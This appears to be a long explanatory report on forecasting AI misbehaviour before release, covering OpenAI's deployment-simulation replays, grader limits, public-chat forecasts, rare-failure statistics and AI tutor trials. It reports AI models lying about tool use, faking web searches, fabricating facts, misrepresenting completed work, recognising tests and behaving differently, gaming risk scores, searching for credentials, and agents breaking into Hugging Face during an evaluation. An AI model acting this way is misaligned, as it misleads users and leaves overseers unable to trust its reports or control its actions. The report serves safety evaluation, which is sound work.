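1. They pick a user's message at random from recent conversations with the current model. Here it is the second question about the fridges.
2. They keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it.
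3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches many such replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. Another language model, the grader, checks each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
6. The team freezes the forecast and the grader's instructions. After release, it runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

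Sampling real messages at random is close to what Brunswik did when he stopped a student at random moments of her day. Such a sample can show how often trouble will occur in ordinary use, as long as people keep using the product in much the same way. The failure rate in most safety tests can't show this, because the requests were chosen because they were likely to cause trouble.

To test the method, Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved producing content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. All were rare, and even the most common appeared in about 320 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4.

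The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved its replica of ChatGPT and registered new ones on 20 April. The main results come from the April forecasts. GPT-5.4 had already been in use for over a month, so these forecasts were too late to inform its release, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

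### Which kinds of misbehaviour became more common?

A developer may first want to know whether a given kind of misbehaviour will rise or fall. OpenAI usually tests this with challenging prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Scores on these prompts were available for nine kinds of forbidden content across three changes of model, giving 27 cases for comparing the two methods.

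| Real change in the rate | Cases | Direction right, deployment simulation | Direction right, challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

Three of the challenging prompts' six errors on the larger changes involved extremist content. All four models passed every challenging prompt on extremism, so the test could not detect any change, although the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It is fair to count these errors because they reflect a defect in the test, but without them the scores would be 9 out of 10 and 7 out of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

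Results on challenging prompts can also mispredict whether failures will become more or less common after release. GPT-5.1 failed 4.1% of the prompts about violent wrongdoing, compared with 1.8% for GPT-5, yet in real use the failure rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. A new model can do worse on the requests that earlier models failed and still do better on the requests people usually make.

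Neither method predicted the direction of the smaller changes much better than chance. When Williams and colleagues included the kinds of misbehaviour that have no challenging prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

### How close were the predicted rates?

Williams and colleagues measure the accuracy of a predicted rate with a multiplicative error:

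multiplicative error = the larger of (predicted ÷ observed) and (observed ÷ predicted)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all the forecasts, where a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5.

Predicted and observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but assuming that nothing will change between models could produce a high correlation too. This is because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000, and a fault that is common in one model is usually common in the next. Williams and colleagues therefore compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a forecast that simply reused GPT-5.2's observed rates.

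Overall, the simulation did no better. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. Six of the 20 show why the result was mixed. Rates are per 100,000 replies, with the multiplicative error in brackets.

| Misbehaviour | Observed, GPT-5.4 | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 (1.0) | 65.0 (3.2) |
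| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 (1.0) | 25.0 (1.6) |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 (1.6) | 17.9 (2.2) |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 (2.5) | 267.7 (1.2) |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 (3.0) | 12.6 (2.5) |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 (21) | 11.0 (3.2) |

The median error across all 20 rates is about 1.5 for both methods. The simulation was off by more than a factor of two in five cases, compared with seven for the other method, but its worst error was much larger.

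That error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. It might do this when working out the running costs of the fridges. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2:

35.2 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 21

OpenAI's forecast implied 170 cases per ten million replies, but the actual rate was 3,520. The previous model's rate was 1,100, so the forecast suggested that the rate had fallen by about 85% when in fact it had more than tripled.

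The formal comparison used a different score, which penalises a forecast according to how improbable it makes the observed count:

loss = −[k × ln(p) + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ n

Here p is the predicted rate, n is the number of replies and k is the number the grader flagged. A lower loss is better. Common faults affect this score more than rare ones, so a few common faults largely decided the result. The simulation's score was much better for lying about tools, but worse by about as much for fabricated facts. If the simulation had no real advantage, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 66% of the time.

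An earlier version of the analysis slightly favoured the simulation because the team miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The team found the mistake after seeing the outcomes and published the correction, although it made the method look worse.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on larger changes, which matter more. It was closer than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Part of this difference comes from grouping the cases by size of change, because the previous rate is necessarily a worse guess when the rate changes more. Before release, a developer doesn't know which group a kind of misbehaviour will fall into.

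The simulation predicted rates more accurately than challenging prompts did for 6 of 9 kinds of content. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but only in an analysis that Williams and colleagues corrected after seeing the outcomes, and they say it should not count as confirmation. With the forecasts made before GPT-5.4's release, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

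Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit in step 4, which looks for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's usual tests did not check for it. The audit found it when the team later simulated GPT-5.1's release, but this was a single, fairly common fault that the team already knew about.

### Outdated conversations or a poor replica?

A forecast can go wrong because people start using ChatGPT differently, or because OpenAI's replica of ChatGPT doesn't behave like the real one. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues measured the two causes separately. To test the replica, they used it to have GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own period of use, then compared these with its real replies. The model and the mix of conversations were the same, so any difference in the rates of behaviour came from the replica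 or from chance. To test the change in use, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to those conversations with its simulated replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's period. Both sets of replies came from the same replica, so the difference came from the conversations.

Most of the largest errors came from the replica. With a perfect replica, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues think the main fault was that they generated the replies with different software from what real users get, which they have since fixed. Tools are harder to replicate, because a web search may return different results than it did a month ago.

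This is mostly good news for OpenAI, since engineers can improve a replica but can't stop users from changing their habits. Outdated conversations still matter. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions during this period, so user habits may not explain all of that variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, but their own forecasts used several weeks of conversations.

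OpenAI now tries to cancel out the replica's errors by simulating both the old and the new model. Suppose the replica halves every rate. If the true rate of a fault rises from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the simulated rate rises from 5 to 10, and OpenAI still correctly predicts that the rate will double. This works only if the replica distorts both models' behaviour to the same degree.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used this approach to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI also tested the replica by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures exclude any error from changes in how people use the model, so a real forecast can't be expected to have the same errors.

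OpenAI also published estimates for GPT-5.5 before its release, but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those estimates with the model's actual behaviour. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of the old simulation until it has checked its estimates.

### Replaying coding sessions

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. An agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and many depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict, such as deleting someone's data.

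Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command or requests a file, this model writes the result. To make its answers realistic, the team gave it four resources:

- the original session, so that it can return the same result if the new agent makes the same call
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can safely run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
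- access to network services that lets it read data but not change anything

The record of the original session is especially useful for reproducing unexpected failures, such as a service that stopped responding. These failures often lead agents to misbehave, so a simulation in which every tool works would probably make an agent look safer than it is. But the record is less useful when the new agent approaches the task differently.

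The team tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge built on GPT-5.4 compared the real and simulated endings of a session and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, while also improving the judge. In later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked the simulated ending about 42% of the time.

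A realistic simulated session is useful only if the agent also misbehaves about as often as it does in real use. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. OpenAI later forecast that severe actions, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored employees' real use of GPT-5.6 Sol, it found similar increases. This is encouraging, but some of the replayed sessions came from employees who were already using a near-final version of the model, which made the test easier than forecasting a new deployment.

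OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from replaying 54,218 coding tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's replays and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. Its reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognised the replays, but it could have recognised some without showing it in its reasoning.

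### Public conversations as a substitute

ChatGPT's records are private, so outside evaluators can't use this method on them, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with OpenAI's private records.

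| Source of the conversations | Average multiplicative error |
|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT use | 1.75 |
| WildChat | 2.44 |

Predictions based on WildChat were less accurate, as one would expect from chats that were two or three years old, but they were still useful. They correctly identified which of two models would show more of a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

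Some predictions were much further off than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the same test with two more models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If WildChat gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. An evaluator could use these predictions to tell common faults from very rare ones, but not to decide whether a rate is acceptable.

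The errors were largest for the faults most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that these errors were about 37 times larger than the rest. A few extreme misses probably explain much of that figure, because the average error they report across the misaligned behaviours, most of which belong to this group, is only 3.6. Even so, WildChat is clearly a poor substitute for agents' work, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting.

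Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, which makes some dishonesty hard to detect. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the grader has to know that the model was less sure than it sounded.

### What a replay leaves out

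Each replay ends after one reply, so the user never reacts to the new model. A real user might trust it more, ask it for riskier things or argue with it. The user's earlier messages in the replay were also written in response to the old model. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments. This result gives some reassurance about rates averaged over all conversations, but much less about harms that develop over weeks, such as dependence on an AI companion.

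Replaying past conversations with the new model could have caught the sycophancy in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, but only if someone had listed sycophancy as a behaviour to check or the audit had found it.

Users' reactions can reveal faults that nobody had listed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a way to find them by analysing how people respond to a model in real conversations, but this finds the faults only after the model has been released.

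A more basic problem is that past conversations don't cover new features. If a chatbot gains the ability to buy things, its old conversations won't show how it will spend people's money. Even for existing features, the sample may miss the settings where an agent behaves worst. The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and replays of employees' ordinary coding tasks would probably have given little warning of the break-in. Samples of this size are also too small to detect faults that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages.

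The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded companies that build products on OpenAI's models. People may be more likely to choose a temporary chat when they have something to hide, so some kinds of misbehaviour could be more common than the measured rates suggest.

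The grader's mistakes are harder to spot, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast will look perfect even though both rates are half what they should be. False alarms can also make an improvement look smaller. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 10 replies per 100,000, and a new model cuts the real number of bad replies from 10 to 5. The measured rate falls from 20 to 15, which looks like an improvement of 25% instead of 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts raises more false alarms than its other graders. Williams and colleagues add that graders may miss deception if future models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

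A check by people outside OpenAI would help with several of these problems, but OpenAI made all the forecasts described so far, chose the graders and held the data. Outsiders can use WildChat to make a forecast but not to score it. Sheahan and Carroll used it to rank 15 models from four companies, and their order was almost identical to one from Petri's synthetic audits for the 11 models that appeared in both. But they had no records of real use from the other companies, so they could not check whether the ranking was right. The grader was also an OpenAI model, which might favour other OpenAI models, although a second OpenAI grader gave nearly the same order.

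Some companies run simulations before release without trying to forecast exact rates. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests new versions of its customer-service agents. Nubank can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, using tools that return made-up results in the same format as real results. These simulations have exposed failed tool calls and a misconfigured server. Nubank uses them to discard bad versions and uses results from real customers to decide which of the remaining versions to deploy.

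## What can a test without failures say about rare ones?

A developer may test a model on a few thousand conversations, or replay a million old ones, and then release it to people who send it billions of messages. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gets a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, so it gives one harmful reply a day on average. A test of 1,000 of the same queries would find no harmful replies 99.9% of the time.

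### The rule of three

Suppose every conversation has the same chance of failure, p, and the conversations are independent. The chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. To see how high the failure rate could be after a clean test, find the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound and the shortcut the rule of three. After 300 conversations without a failure, the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The chance that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what was known before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

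Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new kinds of keyhole surgery. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can't rule out a death rate of 3%.

Now suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, an example that Williams and colleagues use to illustrate the limits of replaying old conversations. The chance of seeing the failure at least once in a sample of 1 million is

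1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer who tests a million will see none about 90% of the time, yet a billion real conversations would contain about 100. By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 3 failures per million, so the developer can't rule out 3,000 failures in a billion. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million would take 30 million conversations without a failure.

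The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Faults that nobody has thought of are even harder to rule out. Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, which would give a bound of about one in 233,000 under the rule of three. But they assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new faults. They therefore claimed only to have ruled out new faults more common than about one in 35,000.

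### How much should a clean result change anyone's mind?

A likelihood ratio compares how well two explanations predict a result. For a test without failures, it is the chance of seeing no failures at a higher failure rate divided by the chance of seeing none at a lower rate. A ratio of 1 means the test gives no reason to prefer either rate.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through the case of a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. Suppose the model fails on either 0.1% or 0.05% of such prompts:

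chance of a clean result at 0.1% = 0.999^520 ≈ 0.594

chance of a clean result at 0.05% = 0.9995^520 ≈ 0.771

likelihood ratio = 0.594 / 0.771 ≈ 0.77

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now lower the probability of the higher one only slightly, from 50% to about 44%.

The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common failures. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a test without failures has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07 and lowers the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. Kaur uses this to argue against critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The table, based on Kaur's figures, gives the chance that a model passes without any failures.

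| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 prompts without a failure, so even a modest test with no failures is strong evidence against a failure rate that high.

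How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test. The likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe then has to fall to 0.01 to justify release. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts without a failure. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000.

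Kaur also says that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, which is true but easy to misread, because both results favour a lower failure rate. A test of 520 prompts should produce about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. A single failure is therefore evidence for 0.5% over 1%, though weaker evidence than a test with no failures.

These figures are too optimistic if the prompts resemble one another. Testers often write a few dozen templates and reword each one many times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If each template has ten versions that all succeed or fail together, 520 prompts amount to 52 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 0.6% to about 6%. If each template instead has 25 versions whose outcomes have a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to roughly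 153 independent ones.

An upper bound can also mislead people who treat it as an estimate. Suppose a new model has no failures in 300 prompts, while the old one had 20 in 10,000. The new model's upper bound of 1% is higher than the old one's measured rate of 0.2%, but only because the new model has had less testing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds out of caution can lead to worse decisions later, and recommends combining the test result with what else is known about the risk.

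### When a search finds nothing

The same reasoning applies when testers search for a failure, but the whole campaign then counts as one trial, because each attempt builds on the last. Suppose a team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. In Kaur's example, with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reach the same ratio.

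But if the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure gives a ratio of 0.67. Interpreting a failed search therefore requires the team's success rates against both unsafe and acceptable models. Developers can estimate the rate for unsafe models by giving the team a model with a known flaw. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often testers break them. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate.

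### Extrapolating from near misses

A simple count of failures ignores how close the model came to failing. A prompt that got a safe reply might get a bad one if the tester sent it another thousand times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast how the model will handle the worst prompts it meets after release:

1. They estimate the chance p that each test prompt gets a bad reply.
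2. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. They take the ten highest scores and work out how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, roughly one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest score and one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. They fit a straight line that relates the scores to the logarithm of their rarity, and extend it to rarer prompts.

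A straight line is a reasonable guess because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. In this invented example, the score rises by 0.5 each time prompts become ten times rarer.

| Rarity of the prompt | Score | Chance of a bad reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
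| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

Even if the developer saw no bad replies to the 1,000 test prompts, it could still forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts would get a bad reply about a fifth of the time.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to make forecasts, then checked the forecasts on 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of the experiments, a "bad reply" meant one particular harmful sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute.

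The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5 in a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term.

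These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating over a millionfold increase, a thousand times the largest they tested.

Later work gives reason for doubt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, all fairly small open models from Google and Alibaba.

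The line fails if the tail isn't straight, or if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, so the line described only the ordinary prompts. A larger set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one attack.

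Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until its worst failures fall closer to the line. On new sets of toxic WildChat prompts, this cut the squared forecast error to about a third. They acknowledge that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They found no sign of this when they checked longer replies in the password experiment.

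Angell and colleagues report more accurate forecasts on reworded harmful requests, but their test was easier. They used 30% of 7,725 requests to predict results on the other 70%, a set only about twice as large. They also split the requests at random, so both sets probably included rewordings of the same original requests.

### Importance sampling

Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 10 million ordinary trials, according to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by testing more often where failures are more likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

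Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations involve medicines, and the developer expects most of the serious failures to occur in those conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would include about 10,000 involving medicines. The developer could instead make them half the sample, or 500,000. Each failure among them would then count as 0.02 of a failure (1% / 50%), because these conversations are 50 times as common in the sample as in actual use. Williams and colleagues suggest a version of this for future replays.

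Angell and colleagues apply the idea to a model's replies. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect replies from the altered version, and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them:

estimated rate = 50 × (1/1,000) / 500 = 1 in 10,000

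With 500 replies from the original model, the developer would have seen no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

On 313 harmful requests, these estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely reply, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. Small changes in wording also mattered. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewording raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would reply harmfully from about one in a million to 19%.

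This method needs access to the model's weights, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that producing so many harmful replies may itself be dangerous if the failures are severe. Importance sampling can also miss failures altogether. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used it to search for inputs that made very small models produce a chosen word, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It did better than extrapolating from the models' internal activity, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, the search often finds no input that triggers them. The estimate is then zero, which is no more reassuring than any other test without failures.

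Testers without access to a model's weights can estimate the rate of a rare failure in steps. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the chance of an extremely long reply is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. At each step, the tester makes small changes to the prompts that produced the longest replies. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long replies. They caution that the results don't measure how often this happens with real users, because a formula generated the prompts.

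### When real prompts differ from test prompts

All these methods apply to real use only if the test prompts come from the same population as real ones, or if there is a known way to correct for the difference. Suppose an airline's agent handles 100,000 test chats about flights without a serious failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the rate of serious failures in chats of that kind. If the airline then lets the agent settle claims for lost luggage, the agent could fail on every claim without contradicting the test result.

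Benchmark prompts often come from a different population than real users' messages. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real users' messages and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The benchmarks' designers wanted the prompts to resemble attacks, so this difference doesn't make them bad tests of misuse. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

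Rare failures are especially sensitive to small changes in use. If a new kind of request makes up one in 100,000 conversations and the model always fails on it, a billion conversations will contain about 10,000 failures. A fresh sample of 10,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of containing no such requests. Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts while a model is in use, which would help with gradual changes but could still miss a request this rare.

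Attackers can change the population much faster. If somebody posts a prompt that reliably causes the one-in-10-million failure and 50,000 people try it, about 50,000 more failures will occur, even though the original estimate was correct.

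## Do test results hold up in schools, hospitals and software teams?

Even a test on a perfect sample of real conversations covers only the model's replies. In an organisation, somebody has to read the reply, believe it, find time to act on it and take responsibility for the consequences. A teacher decides whether a class uses an AI tutor. A busy clinician may dismiss a correct warning rather than spend ten minutes reconsidering the case. A programmer's colleagues have to approve her code before customers get it, and exam rules or hospital protocols may forbid what a model suggests. Most of these constraints reduce the benefit that a test would predict, although a careful reviewer can also catch errors that a test would count against the model.

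Hospitals had this problem before they had language models. Epic, an American company whose software stores many hospitals' patient records, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

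The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Staff would have had to investigate about eight alerts to find one case. The alerts also added little to what staff already knew, since only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time.

### Three trials of AI tutors

AI tutors do well when researchers arrange the tutoring. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. Three randomised trials published in 2026 tested the effect of adding AI tutors to ordinary teaching in schools and universities.

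The most successful trial took place in Sierra Leone. In *Teaching with Gemini*, Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI (2026) randomly assigned half of 48 maths classes to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Scores on a test written by an outside organisation rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

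*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who were behind in maths already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions practising on the Khan Academy website, where an AI tutor called Khanmigo offered hints instead of answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without the tutor.

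Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 University of Maryland instructors would add an AI assistant to their course websites in autumn 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
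| Students | Ages 13 and over | Grades 6 to 8, behind in maths | Undergraduates |
| Who started a conversation | Teacher, in a lesson | Usually the student, in a compulsory session | Student, at any time |
| Use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | Typical student messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Remedial lessons, often with other maths software | Same or similar courses |
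| Outcome | Independent maths test | Standardised maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 (−0.29 across all courses) |

### Why did the results differ?

The Maryland result is hard to explain as an effect of tutoring. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those did so once. If the whole loss across all courses had fallen on these users, each would have lost

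0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

That is like a student falling from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, an implausibly large effect for a few questions to a chatbot. Most instructors had also left the assistant in its default mode, which answers questions directly. Only two had the tutoring mode on at the end of the term.

Offering the assistant could have affected students who never used it, for example by making them feel freer to use other chatbots. But with only 30 instructors, chance differences between the groups could also have affected the results. The largest measured effect was a fall of 0.90 standard deviations in recorded participation, which includes discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments. If a few instructors set less of this work, recorded participation would be lower for all their students. The study is better evidence that students may ignore an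 assistant than that using one harms them.

The gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee is more informative because both trials used standardised tests and found gains. One reason for the gap was probably how students used the tutor. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student consulted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Others were bare answers, "idk", or requests for jokes. When Khan Academy began opening the chat window automatically in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to the tutor.

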